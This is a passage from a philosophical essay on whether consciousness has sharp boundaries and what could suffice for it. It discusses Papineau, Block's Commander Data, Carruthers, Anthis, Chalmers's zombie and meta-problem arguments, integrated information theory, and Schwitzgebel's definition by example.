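Papineau ends with one clear distinction, between states we can think about in this way and states we can't. He calls the general concept of consciousness "irredeemably vague" when people apply it more widely. He guesses that scientists could show that cows definitely feel pain, because the concept of pain has more content than the concept of consciousness. But it may be indeterminate whether lobsters feel pain, and more so whether alien creatures and future machines do.

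He isn't happy to stop there, because people want to know whether they may drop live lobsters into boiling water, and if he is right, they can't find out through research whether lobsters are conscious. Asking about pain instead helps in some cases, but not with states for which humans have no concept, such as whatever a bat has when it finds its way by echoes. He admits he isn't sure how to make further progress.

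His guess about cows matters for sufficient conditions because he also holds that whatever is in pain is conscious. If a cow is definitely in pain, then it is definitely conscious, and whatever is sufficient for its pain is sufficient for consciousness. So his argument leaves room for many sufficient conditions, perhaps one for each kind of state that we have a good enough concept of, but it counts against a single condition that would divide everything in the universe into two groups.

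### Commander Data

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, agrees that a science based on humans is hard to extend to other beings, but he is a realist about consciousness. He thinks we should expect by default that consciousness has a physical nature, and he allows that there may be facts about which beings are conscious that we can't discover, even when we know how those beings work.

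Block's example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court has to decide whether a scientist may take Data apart without knowing whether he can be put back together. Block's version of Data matches us in every way we know about from common sense. For example, damage puts him in a state that makes him moan. But his brain might consist of silicon chips, and its mechanisms share nothing relevant with ours that a toaster's don't also share.

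Data's behaviour gives us some reason to think that he is conscious, but Block points out that a discovery about his construction could weaken it. For example, we might find that the state he has in place of pain is one that, in humans, regulates the pituitary gland and involves no experience. Block stipulates that we find nothing like this. Data is just made differently from us, which isn't enough to show that he feels nothing. So we have no good ground for believing either that he is conscious or that he isn't, and Block says we have no idea what such a ground would look like.

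He considers some candidates. Perhaps a person could connect her brain to Data's and see through his eyes, but her own brain might then be supplying whatever his lacked. Or perhaps scientists could find laws of human experience and check whether Data obeys them. In the human senses, how strong something feels is proportional to the strength of the stimulus raised to some power:

perceived intensity ∝ (stimulus intensity)ⁿ

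The exponent n differs from one sense to another. The law holds for the brightness of lights and even for how full a mouth feels as an experimenter stuffs it with wads of paper. If Data broke this law, we would have to ask whether he has no sensations or whether the law is about neurons rather than sensations. Block thinks we can't settle either question without settling the other. Someone trying to apply the 35 to 75 hertz finding to a lobster would face much the same problem.

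Papineau and the philosopher Hartry Field suggested to Block that there is no fact about whether Data is conscious. If explorers found an alien plant that resembled wood in some ways and not in others, they would have to decide whether to call it wood. On their view, we would have to decide in the same way whether to call Data conscious.

Block replies by contrasting "conscious" with "water". Existing usage doesn't determine whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is a kind of water. We could decide either way, and then there would be nothing more to ask. But if we decided to use "conscious" narrowly, so that it didn't apply to Data, we could still wonder whether his states feel the same as ours. Block thinks no new word or stipulation would get rid of this question.

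He adds that a physicalist can make sense of there being an answer. Consciousness might be nothing more than the organization that common sense knows about, which Data shares. Or it might be an either-or property, which a being has if it has our sort of mechanism or Data's. Block doesn't see how anyone could know that either view was true. When molten glass hardens without forming a crystal lattice, scientists treat this and lattice formation as two processes with two explanations, rather than saying that freezing is "lattice formation or the other thing". But he says this is no reason to think that the either-or view of consciousness is false, because "epistemic considerations alone do not show metaphysical indeterminacy". In his view, a fish may be a borderline case of consciousness, and so may Data, but our ignorance about Data doesn't make him one.

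Block is right about that, but Papineau doesn't argue from ignorance alone. He asks what could have attached the word "conscious" to one property rather than another, since we learned it from human cases and don't associate it with a role that could guide us beyond them. When Block asks whether Data's states feel the same as ours, Papineau can reply that the same problem applies to "feel". Block can answer that he knows what he is asking because he knows what his own states feel like. Neither seems to have a further argument that the other would have to accept.

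Block argues only that anyone who accepts both realism and default physicalism will end up in this uncomfortable position, and he allows that the discomfort might be a reason to give up one of them. One way out he lists, which is close to Papineau's view, is to say that we can compare experiences only between beings with the same physical basis, so there may be no fact about Data.

### Monkeys and babies

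In *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much*, Carruthers (2005) reported that few animals are likely to have conscious experiences on higher-order thought accounts, including his own. He has since changed his mind, and now says that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. Villena, in a review of Carruthers's 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* that shares its title, writes that readers will find neither a categorical yes nor a categorical no in the book.

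Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls this view nihilism and traces it to a combination of two theses, one of which is global workspace theory. Carruthers gives a short version of his case in The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*. It depends on how we think about our own experiences, which we do by attending to a state and thinking of it as "this". He says such thoughts are private. When we have them, we follow no public rules, defer to no experts, and assume nothing about the state's underlying nature.

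Carruthers draws a comparison with a woman who is moving to a new city and exclaims, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" She is responding to a mixture of things and couldn't say what they all are. He suggests that another neighbourhood is of the same sort if someone who judged exactly as she does would say so after seeing it.

Now she asks whether a monkey's mind contains a state of *this* sort. To apply the same test, we would have to put her ways of judging into the monkey's mind and see what judgments resulted. But a monkey that could reflect on its own perceptual states would have a very different mind from an actual monkey. So we can't use the test to learn about monkeys as they are, and Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether they have states of this sort. He says the same of human infants.

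One reader of the post asked whether this showed only that infants lack the *concept* of experience, not that they lack experience. You can't learn a snowflake's shape by touching it with a warm finger, because the snowflake melts, but it still has a shape. Carruthers could answer that we know what we mean by the snowflake's shape apart from the test, but "this sort" has no meaning apart from its test. He grants that the question about the monkey would have a clear answer if experiences had special inner qualities, but he denies that they do. So his argument can't persuade anyone who believes in such qualities. A physicalist could also resist it by saying that "this" refers directly to whatever physical state the thinker is in, which a monkey either shares or doesn't.

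Papineau's version is easier to believe than Carruthers's. Papineau rejected one theory because it implied that a hurt baby feels nothing. Carruthers says only that there is no fact about whether the baby has experiences like ours, but most parents will find that almost as hard to accept.

Another reader asked how many systems in the brain must receive a broadcast before it makes something conscious, and whether one would be enough. Carruthers answered that there is no fact of the matter once we move away from the set of systems in a mature human. His theory therefore gives a sufficient condition only for adult humans, in whom a content is conscious if it enters the workspace and reaches the usual systems. The theory doesn't settle whether reaching fewer systems would be enough, and he doesn't think research could settle it.

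In *The problem of animal consciousness*, a set of lecture slides, Carruthers (2018) imagines that we know everything about how the minds of a chicken, a salmon and a honey bee work. He argues that someone who then called one of them conscious, or conscious to some degree, would only be putting it in a category, and that this would be "stipulated, not discovered." Talk of degrees would need a scale of similarity to human minds, and he doubts that minds fall along a single line. He would rather people studied how different minds work and asked separately how much each kind matters. Simon writes in *Human and Animal Minds*, another review of the book, that Carruthers thinks his conclusion changes nothing in ethics, because consciousness isn't what matters morally.

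### An argument from definitions

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without leaning on intuitions or analogies. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People define consciousness in phrases such as "what it is like" to be something, and they ask questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?"
2. All the common definitions are imprecise.
3. The questions assume a precise answer.
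4. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort all entities by whether, and how far, they have it.
6. So consciousness, as a property that different beings might share, does not exist.

Premise 5 sets a very demanding standard for existence. Because "bald" has borderline cases, baldness doesn't exist by this standard, and neither do wetness and brightness. Anthis accepts this but says these properties exist in a looser, everyday sense, as clusters of similar cases. Consciousness could exist in that sense too, which would make the conclusion much less startling than it sounds.

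Elsewhere in the paper, Anthis requires only that someone could sort "the vast majority" of entities, and claims that the argument works with either definition. That claim seems wrong if the complaint is only that "conscious" is imprecise. A barber who can't say exactly when a thinning customer becomes bald can still classify most customers. For the argument to work with the weaker definition, "conscious" has to leave far more cases unsettled than "bald" does.

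Anthis thinks "conscious" is worse off, and illustrates this with an invented word. Someone draws circles, triangles and squiggles on a sheet of paper, points at one and says, "That is a baltad." Nobody can tell which of the other shapes are baltads, and if the speaker has no rule in mind, there is nothing to find out. Anthis doesn't dispute that each of us can point to our own experience, but argues that this likewise doesn't define a property that other beings either have or lack.

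This repeats Papineau's point about lists and has the same problem. A baltad has no known causes or effects, but we know a good deal about what produces pain and what pain makes people do. That knowledge let Papineau extend "pain" to cows.

A realist will reject premise 2. She can say that "there is something it is like" is precise, and that we don't know how to check whether it is true of a program. Anthis asks what we would check for if we understood every detail of an advanced AI. The realist replies that we would be in the position Block describes with Data, and that a being who really knew everything would also know whether the AI had experiences. Whether she is right depends on whether there is a fact about this to know, which is what she and Anthis disagreed about at the start. Anthis grants that the core argument rests on whether we accept the intuition that consciousness exists,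 so the argument still depends on intuition.

Anthis also imagines scientists finding a circuit in the human brain that they could switch off, after which people would report that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. The scientists might then find that AIs reported experiences if and only if they had this circuit. Anthis considers this extremely unlikely, but says that the vagueness would then matter little in practice. If so, we can't rule out from the definitions alone that research could supply the boundary they lack.

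### Isn't the difference obvious?

When a dentist's drill hits a nerve, the patient feels a great deal of pain without an anaesthetic and nothing with one. This difference is so plain that it can seem absurd to say that "conscious" doesn't mark a real one.

People who deny that feelings exist get little sympathy. Irvine and Sprevak collect some of the reactions, including Galen Strawson's remark that such people "seem to be out of their minds". But Irvine and Sprevak also distinguish denying that something exists from wanting scientists to stop talking about it. The physicist Ernst Mach didn't believe in atoms but thought physicists should go on using the idea. Papineau, Carruthers and Anthis all stop short of saying that people feel nothing. Papineau believes in pains and objects only to general theories of consciousness. Carruthers wants people to stop asking whether animals are conscious.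 Anthis denies that the general property exists but recommends keeping the word.

Papineau says there is something it is like to be in many human states, and nothing it is like to be in many others. He denies only that this distinction divides all of reality in two. Similarly, the difference between up and down is clear on Earth, but that doesn't mean there is a fact about which way is up in the space between galaxies.

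The obvious reply is that "up" depends on a nearby planet, while a lobster's pain, if it has any, doesn't depend on us or our words. Papineau seems to take this seriously. In a 2002 passage that Anthis quotes, he says he doesn't mean that there is "anything vague about how it is for the octopus itself". He says the vagueness lies in our concepts, which may not determine whether the octopus's state counts as pain. But if there is a way it is for the octopus, then the octopus has experiences, and "conscious" applies to it. If he means only that the octopus is in some definite physical state, the same is true of a stone, and he hasn't yet said anything about feeling.

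## The case that experience is either present or absent

Realists think there is an answer about the octopus, however vague our words may be. Chalmers thinks that questions such as whether a mouse has beliefs, whether bacteria learn or whether a computer virus is alive are usually best answered "in a sense yes, in a sense no", because the answer depends on where we draw the boundaries of the words. But he thinks a mouse either has experiences or has none, and that we can't change that by choosing a definition.

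Even if the answer isn't up to us, there may not always be one, so whether experience can be borderline needs separate arguments. Before those arguments matter, a realist has to show that the question about the mouse can stay open once we know how its brain works, which the argument from the half-built car is meant to rule out.

### What follows from the parts

An engineer with the complete plans of a car can work out how it will drive. She may not immediately foresee everything, such as a steering wheel that shakes at 90 kilometres an hour, but it all follows from the parts and how they fit together. Similarly, birds in computer simulations form flocks when each bird follows a few simple rules. Hardly anyone would predict this from reading the rules, but someone who knows where every bird is at every moment has all the information she needs to tell whether there is a flock.

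Chalmers thinks that nearly everything in nature, including waterfalls, digestion and language, has a relation to the physical facts that he calls logical supervenience. Facts of some kind logically supervene on the physical facts if no two logically possible worlds have the same physical facts but differ in facts of that kind. For example, two worlds with the same atoms moving in the same way could not differ in whether a car drives.

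A neuroscientist with the complete plans of a mouse could work out that it will freeze when it smells a cat and that tomorrow it will avoid the corner where it smelled the cat. On Chalmers's view, she couldn't work out whether it feels afraid, because the plans describe only how the mouse's parts fit together and what they do, and from such facts she can deduce only more facts of the same sort. She could work it out if "afraid" just meant being in a state that makes an animal freeze and learn, but Chalmers objects that such definitions change the subject. He compares them to defining "world peace" as "a ham sandwich", which would make world peace much easier to achieve.

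He answers the comparison with life in a similar way. In his account, vitalists mostly doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living things do, and biologists removed that doubt by showing how they could. The vital spirit was only a guess about how living things did these things, so people could drop it when they found a better explanation. But experience is one of the things we wanted to explain, rather than a guess made to explain something else.

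This answers the precedent well, since it gives a reason why people were right to give up one deep fact and might be right to keep another. But it assumes that experience is something other than what brains do. Someone who accepts the car argument will say that feeling afraid is also something a mouse's brain does.

### A world without experience

To support his view, Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin. Chalmers is looking out of the window at some trees, eating a chocolate bar and noticing a dull ache in his right shoulder. His twin has the same molecules in the same arrangement and is in the same surroundings. The twin's brain processes the same information and he behaves the same way, but there is nothing it is like to be him. A zombie world is a world of such people.

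1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. It is logically possible for a world to be physically identical to ours and to lack them.
3. So the facts about experience are further facts about our world, in addition to the physical facts.
4. So physicalism is false.

Chalmers understands physicalism (he calls it materialism) as the view that the physical facts settle all the others. He borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God still had to make sure that the facts about consciousness held after fixing all the physical facts.

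The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Chalmers compares the zombie to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody has built one, but the description contains no contradiction, and anyone who thinks it does should identify the contradiction, not just insist that a unicycle can't be that tall. Likewise, he sees no contradiction in the description of a zombie, and he thinks that anyone who claims there is one should show where it is.

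Chalmers also uses a case from Block in which the people of China each play the part of one brain cell, signalling to one another by radio, and together control a robot body. Many people doubt that this arrangement would feel anything. Chalmers suspects that it would, but his argument requires only that the doubters aren't contradicting themselves. If they aren't, then the organization of a brain doesn't logically guarantee experience when people carry it out. He can't see how replacing the people with neurons would change that.

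Chalmers rejects the objection that nobody can imagine a brain in enough detail to say whether experience could be missing from it. He argues that we don't have to picture every neuron, because the detail could matter only through what it enables the brain to do, such as perceive, categorize and report, and we can imagine all of that without experience.

The zombie case seems less secure than the unicycle case. We understand unicycles well enough to check the whole description for a contradiction. To check the zombie's description, we would most need to know how the brain works, and nobody can fill in that part yet. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, may be a necessary truth even though nobody can see why. The link between brains and experience may also be necessary in a way we are too limited to see. Chalmers replies that we can't settle an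 unproved conjecture by imagining it, whereas he finds the zombie world clearly conceivable. A reader who finds it less clear has no strong reason to accept premise 2.

### Laws that link brains to experience

Chalmers thinks that the laws of nature rule out zombies in the actual world. If he is right, saying that a brain process is sufficient for pain means that some basic law guarantees pain wherever the process occurs.

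According to Chalmers, these psychophysical laws would hold at all times and places, so a copy of him that popped into existence a million years ago would have been just as conscious as he is. They would leave the laws of physics unchanged, since physics already accounts for every movement. He expects them to be simple, because the basic laws of physics usually are. Experience might be a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, or it might come from more basic non-physical features.

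On this view, the question of what is sufficient for consciousness is about something definite. Simple laws that apply everywhere also apply to the mouse, whether or not anyone knows those laws. Papineau's researcher with her lobster would still find it hard to learn which law was correct.

This is why Chalmers compares consciousness to electromagnetism, which physicists added to the basic features of nature. Physicalists prefer to compare it to temperature, which we can derive from the motion of a gas's molecules. Chalmers agrees that we can derive temperature this way, but says we can't derive experience even from a complete description of the neurons. A physicalist who keeps the comparison therefore has to say that pain is a brain process even though nobody can derive one from the other.

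But the comparison with electromagnetism has a weakness too. Physicists added charge and its laws because mechanics couldn't explain some of the movements they saw, such as a compass needle turning near an electric current. According to Chalmers, physics is "a closed, consistent theory even without experience", so no movement would give physicists a reason to add experience to their list of basic things. He would say that we have another reason to add it, namely that we have experiences. That may be a good reason, but it differs from the one physicists had for adding charge, so the precedent shows only that scientists can respectably add to the list.

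### A condition with a number in it

Integrated information theory (IIT) shows what an exact condition could look like. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, begin with five features they think every experience obviously has: it exists, has parts, is specific, is unified and has definite limits. As an example of unity, someone who sees the word HONEYMOON has one experience of the whole word, not separate experiences of HONEY and MOON. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have an experience with these features.

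Their answer depends on a quantity called Φ (phi). In outline, one calculates it like this.

1. Take a set of connected parts, such as neurons or logic gates, in the state they are in now. Work out what this state implies about the set's state a moment ago and a moment from now. For example, some gates switch on only when both of their inputs are on. If such a gate is on now, both inputs were on a moment ago. Do this for each part and for each combination of parts.
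2. Divide the set in two, so that the halves no longer affect each other, and do the calculation again. Measure how much the result has changed.
3. Try every way of dividing the set, and keep the smallest change.

If C(S) is the result for the whole set S, C(S/P) is the result after division P, and D measures the difference between two results, then

Φ(S) = min over P of D[C(S), C(S/P)]

Φ measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately. Two lamps on separate circuits have a Φ of zero because neither affects the other.

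A Φ above zero isn't enough for consciousness. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair has a Φ above zero, but nobody thinks the conversation is a third mind. Tononi and Koch therefore count a system as conscious only if its Φ is a maximum, which means roughly that it is above zero and higher than the Φ of any system that shares parts with it. Each person's brain contains such a maximum, but the pair has a much lower Φ than either, so it doesn't count. In one of their worked examples, five small circuits each have a Φ of 0.19, while the larger system they form has a Φ of 0.03, so only the five circuits count. Tononi and Koch argue that without this rule, we would count the same causes more than once.

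By this rule, a single photodiode (a light sensor) connected to a one-bit memory has a little experience. According to Tononi and Koch, it is conscious of one distinction, between *this* and *not this*, but not of light and dark, which would take many more concepts. They admit that this is strongly counterintuitive, and critics have objected to what the theory implies about very small networks. Tononi and Koch compare the photodiode to matter at one degree above absolute zero, which is as cold as anything gets for practical purposes but still contains some heat. Similarly, people who wake from dreamless sleep report nothing, though some part of the sleeping brain probably had a Φ above zero.

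In this theory, consciousness comes in amounts and also has a sharp boundary, as the coins in a jar do. A human brain has far more of it than a photodiode. A grain of sand has none, and neither does a network in which signals only ever move forward, from one layer to the next. Tononi and Koch describe two small circuits that give the same outputs for the same inputs, one with feedback and one without. The first has a Φ above zero, and the second has a Φ of exactly zero. (The second isn't a zombie in Chalmers's sense, because the two circuits differ physically.)

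They also predict that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres connecting the two halves of a brain, at some point a tiny further change would turn one mind into two. This would happen when the Φ of the whole brain fell below that of each half.

An engineer building a mind in stages could therefore add a column for Φ to the mechanic's table. The neighbour's question would then have an answer at every stage, which might even change from no to yes while every column that recorded behaviour stayed the same.

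Tononi and Koch say that an experience is identical to the structure that the calculation describes, so they are not proposing that the structure produces the experience. But they also compare experience to mass, as a property that nobody can reduce to anything more basic. They think asking why integrated systems should feel like anything is like asking why our universe obeys quantum mechanics. Here they are closer to Chalmers than to the physicists who explained temperature.

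The available evidence comes mostly from human brains. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report becoming less conscious. The theory explains this, because the cerebellum consists of many small modules that work largely independently and so integrate little information. In other research, scientists send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response. When people are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. Tononi and Koch report that a score for the response's complexity had dropped with the loss of consciousness in everyone tested by then.

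These impressive results support a link between integration and consciousness in people, but they provide much less evidence about the boundary at zero. The score isn't Φ, which nobody can calculate exactly for anything as large as a brain. And if even a sleeping brain has a Φ above zero, the tests compare only degrees of consciousness and never include a case without any. The theory has a sharp boundary partly because Tononi and Koch include definite limits among the features of experience they take to be obvious, and chose the rule about maxima to match. The theory shows that a realist can state an exact condition, but someone who doubts that experience is always definitely present or absent will also doubt the assumption of definite limits.

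### Why descriptions seem to leave the feeling out

Papineau agrees that we can imagine zombies but thinks this shows something about our concepts, not about what is possible. "Judy Garland" and "Frances Gumm" were names for the same person. Someone who doesn't know this can imagine Garland on stage while Gumm sits in the audience, though this is impossible. Papineau says that to imagine zombies, we need only have two concepts of one thing and be able to join them with "is not".

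Papineau illustrates the two concepts with a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything about the physics and physiology of colour vision, but she has spent her life in a black-and-white house. Then she goes out, sees a red rose and learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that she had learned a fact that wasn't physical. Papineau thinks she gained a new way to think about a physical state she already knew about. She can now recreate the experience in imagination and recognize it when it happens again.

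Chalmers replies that someone who knows that Superman can fly but doesn't know that Clark Kent can is also missing the ordinary fact that one man both wears a cape and reports for the *Daily Planet*. Likewise, he argues, if Mary has learned an old fact in a new way, there must be some new fact that connects the two ways. She already knew all the physical facts, so this one can't be physical.

Papineau can reply that our concept of pain refers to pain directly, whereas we identify Superman by a feature, such as his cape. There is therefore no connecting fact about pain for Mary to have missed. Chalmers objects that a similar view, held by the philosopher Brian Loar, puts an arbitrary limit on what is possible. If the zombie world makes perfect sense, he asks, why couldn't God have created it? Papineau would say that God couldn't have left out experience while keeping everything physical, because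 experience isn't a second thing in addition to the physical.

Papineau still has to explain why physicalism *feels* wrong. People soon accept that heat is the motion of molecules, but even those who know the evidence find it hard to believe that pain is cells firing. Our having two concepts of pain doesn't explain this difference, since we have two concepts of heat as well. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* likewise calls the conceptual gap between physical and phenomenal facts a "highly implausible" explanation of people's intuitions.

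Papineau's explanation is that we use a feeling when we think about it from the inside. Someone who imagines a toothache produces a faint copy of one, and someone who attends to her toothache has the real thing in front of her as she thinks. When she thinks about nerve fibres instead, nothing hurts. The scientific description therefore seems to leave out the pain, and it does leave it out in the sense that it doesn't produce any. She then concludes that the description must be about something else, an inference Papineau calls the antipathetic fallacy. We can think about something without producing it, as we do when we think about measles without catching it.

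This account plausibly explains at least part of the intuition, but perhaps not all of it. The phrase "the headache I had last Tuesday" doesn't produce any pain either, yet it doesn't seem to leave the headache out. Papineau could reply that the word "headache" reminds us of the inside way of thinking even when we aren't thinking that way. In any case, he has explained why physicalism would feel wrong even if it were true, so the feeling is weak evidence against it. His evidence for physicalism is his separate argument that pain must be physical because it moves our hands.

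### Explaining the belief away

Chalmers accepts that every movement of his fingers has a physical cause, so there must be a physical explanation of why he typed a book arguing that consciousness isn't physical. The same explanation would also explain why his zombie twin typed the same book. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) asks what follows if scientists find this explanation.

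Suppose a man believes in a ghost because he hears what sounds like footsteps in the attic, and then a plumber shows him that the noise comes from the hot-water pipes. There could still be a ghost, but he no longer has any reason to think so. This is called a debunking argument. Chalmers states the debunking argument about consciousness roughly as follows.

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
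2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs aren't justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified.

Chalmers thinks a realist can resist this in several ways. Physicists could explain why we believe in tables by talking only about particles. We would still be right to believe in tables, because the particles make up the tables and the tables cause the belief. So an explanation of our beliefs about consciousness undermines them only if it describes processes that experience neither causes nor helps to make up. Leaving out the word "consciousness" isn't enough. Chalmers also suggests that a belief about one's own pain may contain the pain, in which case no full explanation of the belief could be independent of the pain.

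He also replies that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so what caused our beliefs about them doesn't matter. This reply is harder to assess. The philosopher Joseph Levine, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Meta Problem of Consciousness*, finds it unclear how such acquaintance could serve as data for a theory.

The argument is a much bigger problem for some realists than for others. A realist who is also a physicalist, as Block is inclined to be, can say that pain is a brain process and that this process makes people say "I'm in pain". Pain then causes reports of pain, just as the table causes reports of the table. The argument is harder to answer for anyone who thinks that physics explains everything people say and that experience is something extra. On that view, the brain produces the right beliefs about experience without any help from experience. Chalmers quotes the writer Eliezer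 Yudkowsky, who says that Chalmers's papers would then be right "by a separate and additional miracle".

Chalmers admits that it is hard to avoid the sense of a coincidence entirely. He could say that a psychophysical law makes our beliefs about experience true, but then it seems lucky that we have that law. Under other laws, we would have had no experience, or would have felt pleasure whenever we said we were in pain. He thinks the most promising solution is to show that experience itself carries out the processes that lead us to talk about it, and so causes our beliefs. Nobody has worked this out in a way that satisfies him.

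### The pain and the belief in it

Chalmers rests his case on an argument separate from these replies. He argues that illusionists who want the problem of consciousness to disappear have to hold that nobody has experiences at all. If they say only that experience lacks some special quality, we can still ask why there is anything it is like to be us. But if nobody has experiences, nobody ever feels pain. People do feel pain, so Chalmers concludes that these illusionists are wrong.

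Illusionists answer that this begs the question. Their theory predicts that Chalmers will find it obvious that he feels pain, whether or not he does. Chalmers agrees, and accepts that his finding it obvious is no evidence against illusionism. But he says he never offered it as evidence: "The datum is that people feel pain." A man with a broken leg, for example, doesn't infer that it hurts from his belief that it hurts.

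Illusionists won't accept that as a datum, and they can explain everything Chalmers says in its defence. The illusionist Frankish (2019) asks what could justify Chalmers's continued confidence once we have explained all the intuitions away. He thinks a realist would need substantial metaphysical assumptions, such as a soul-like substance or a mysterious inner subjectivity, and that it is much simpler to conclude that the intuitions were all there was to explain. Chalmers could reply that simplicity doesn't help a theory that leaves out the pain. From here on, both sides repeat themselves. Chalmers finds the illusionist's side more interesting but still thinks the realist is right, and he concedes that neither side has "a truly satisfactory response" to the charge that its view is absurd. Illusionists would have to explain how a mind without experience could be like *this*, and realists would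 have to show why the processes behind our beliefs about experience depend on it.

Chalmers seems right that we have better evidence for pain than for any theory that denies it exists. But Papineau believes in pain as firmly as Chalmers does, so its existence can't settle their disagreement. A man with a broken leg knows that it hurts, but he can't conclude from this that the pain is something in addition to the activity in his brain, or that every mouse and lobster must either have what he has or lack it. The debunking argument is strongest against these further beliefs about experience, because he can't support them by appealing to his pain.

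## Sufficient conditions without a hidden essence

If someone piled up ten thousand grains of sand one at a time, they would start with a single grain, which isn't a heap, and end with a heap. Nobody could say which grain turned the pile into a heap, and few people would think there was a hidden fact about it. Ten thousand piled grains are still sufficient for a heap.

We could take the same attitude to consciousness. Someone could believe that pain is just activity in the brain, doubt that every mouse and lobster must either have experiences or lack them, and still ask what is sufficient for having them. Her question makes sense as long as "conscious" has some clear cases. How much she can learn from it depends on whether she can find out what makes those cases clear.

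### Five components

Suppose a mind can have five components: perception, memory, attention, self-monitoring and the ability to treat some things as good and others as bad. Suppose also that "conscious" clearly applies to anything with four or five of these, clearly doesn't apply to anything with one or none, and is unclear for anything with two or three. The five components can occur in 32 combinations.

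| Components present | Combinations | Is the system conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 | clearly not |
| 2 or 3 | 20 | unclear |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | clearly |

Most of the combinations are unclear, but any four components are sufficient. At least two are necessary, so a system with fewer than two isn't conscious. Someone who wanted to make the word precise could require two, three or four components, and each rule would fit all the clear cases. The rules disagree about many of the unclear combinations, but they all count a system with any four components as conscious.

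We can't get a single set of minimal sufficient conditions from the table. If the rule requires any four of the five components, there are five such conditions, each leaving out a different component. If it requires any three, there are ten. Nothing about the systems makes one rule correct. The half-built car is therefore a problem for finding a minimal condition, but not for asking what would be enough.

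The table draws sharper boundaries than most vague words have. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a pile *clearly* a heap either, but a cautious person can choose a number well inside the clear cases, such as ten thousand instead of fifty.

A more serious problem is that the example assumes we know which components matter, as we do with cars. An adult who is awake is a clear case of consciousness, but she has a cortex, warm blood and a language as well as all five components, and we don't know which of these matter. We need a way to collect clear cases without assuming a theory, and then a way to find out which of their features matter.

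### Defining by example

Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* lists positive and negative examples of consciousness. The positive examples include the pain of a headache, an imagined tune of "Happy Birthday", sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. The negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the release of growth hormone, a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when she isn't thinking about it, and the brain's response to a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before a second image masks it. He says consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

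He compares this to teaching someone the word "pink". We might show her a pink pen and a pink shirt, mention cherry blossom and ham, and show her some reds and pale blues that aren't pink. It would be odd for her to ask whether pink things have to be less than six miles wide, or to demand a theory of color before she used the word. The negative examples help a lot, and Anthis's "baltad" had none because the speaker only pointed at one shape.

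Schwitzgebel leaves out of both lists disputed cases such as snails and the feeling of your feet in your shoes when you aren't attending to them. He also leaves out any claim that experiences are private, non-physical or impossible to explain. He asks only that the definition let us wonder, at least at first, how experience is related to what the brain does. Similarly, someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until they work out that it never does, because y equals (x − 1)² + 1 and so is always at least 1.

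His definition fails if the positive examples are just "a hodgepodge" with nothing important in common. Borderline cases are compatible with it, and he allows that the concept may be "blurry-edged". So he is a realist about experience but isn't committed to a sharp line between having it and lacking it.

Tomasik replies on Reducing Suffering that the method is less reliable than it looks. Schwitzgebel also uses "furniture" as an example of a word we can define this way, and he lists pictures among the things that aren't furniture. Tomasik first thought that pictures were furniture because, like mirrors, they hang on the wall and decorate a room. The word is even harder to apply outside human homes, for example to a bird's nest, the honey in a hive, or a table in a computer game.

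Tomasik's best comparison is with an image classifier trained to tell deciduous trees from evergreens. If we show it a dandelion, "deciduous" may be the better answer because of the leaves, but dandelions are so unlike trees that we shouldn't put much trust in that answer. Most of Schwitzgebel's examples come from human minds, so Tomasik thinks we should be just as uneasy about extending "conscious" to other creatures.

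He also questions the negative examples. If a snail might be conscious, he says, then the part of the human brain that controls hormones might be too, so it's too early to treat the release of growth hormone as a definite negative case. He points out that many religious people can fairly consistently sort things with souls from things without them, though this doesn't oblige anyone to believe in souls.

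The comparison with souls seems the weakest of these objections. People who put humans on one side and rocks on the other are responding to real differences, and any mistake they make is in their theory about those differences. Schwitzgebel is careful not to include a theory. The dandelion is a better objection, but it applies to new cases, not the clear ones. Tomasik agrees that the examples aren't a hodgepodge, because wide broadcasting of information in the brain already separates the positive examples from the negative ones quite well in humans. This is a large concession, since it suggests that researchers could find a sufficient condition for consciousness, at least in humans.

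A simple model shows how much depends on the negative examples. Ganesh (2021), in *From Quantifying Vagueness to Pan-nifty-ism*, gives each system a score φ for some property. Let η be the lowest score among the clear cases and γ the highest among the clear non-cases. Then:

- a system has the property if φ ≥ η
- it lacks the property if φ ≤ γ
- it is a borderline case if γ < φ < η

Suppose that the shortest clearly tall man is 1.9 metres and the tallest man who clearly isn't tall is 1.7. A man of 1.8 metres is a borderline case, but a height of 1.9 metres is still sufficient for being tall. If someone refuses to accept any clear non-cases, γ, the upper limit for clear non-cases, drops to the bottom of the scale, and everything above the bottom is at least borderline. Ganesh argues that we can build a score in a way that favors panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere or nearly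 everywhere, and that integrated information theory does this. We could give up growth hormone as a negative example without losing much, but if we gave up all the negative examples, we could hardly say that anything clearly wasn't conscious.

### Two ways for a kind to be real

We can learn more from examples if they belong to a natural kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes natural kinds as real groupings that people discover by investigating the world. Water is the usual example. Every sample consists of H2O, which explains why sugar that dissolves in one glass of water will also dissolve in the next.

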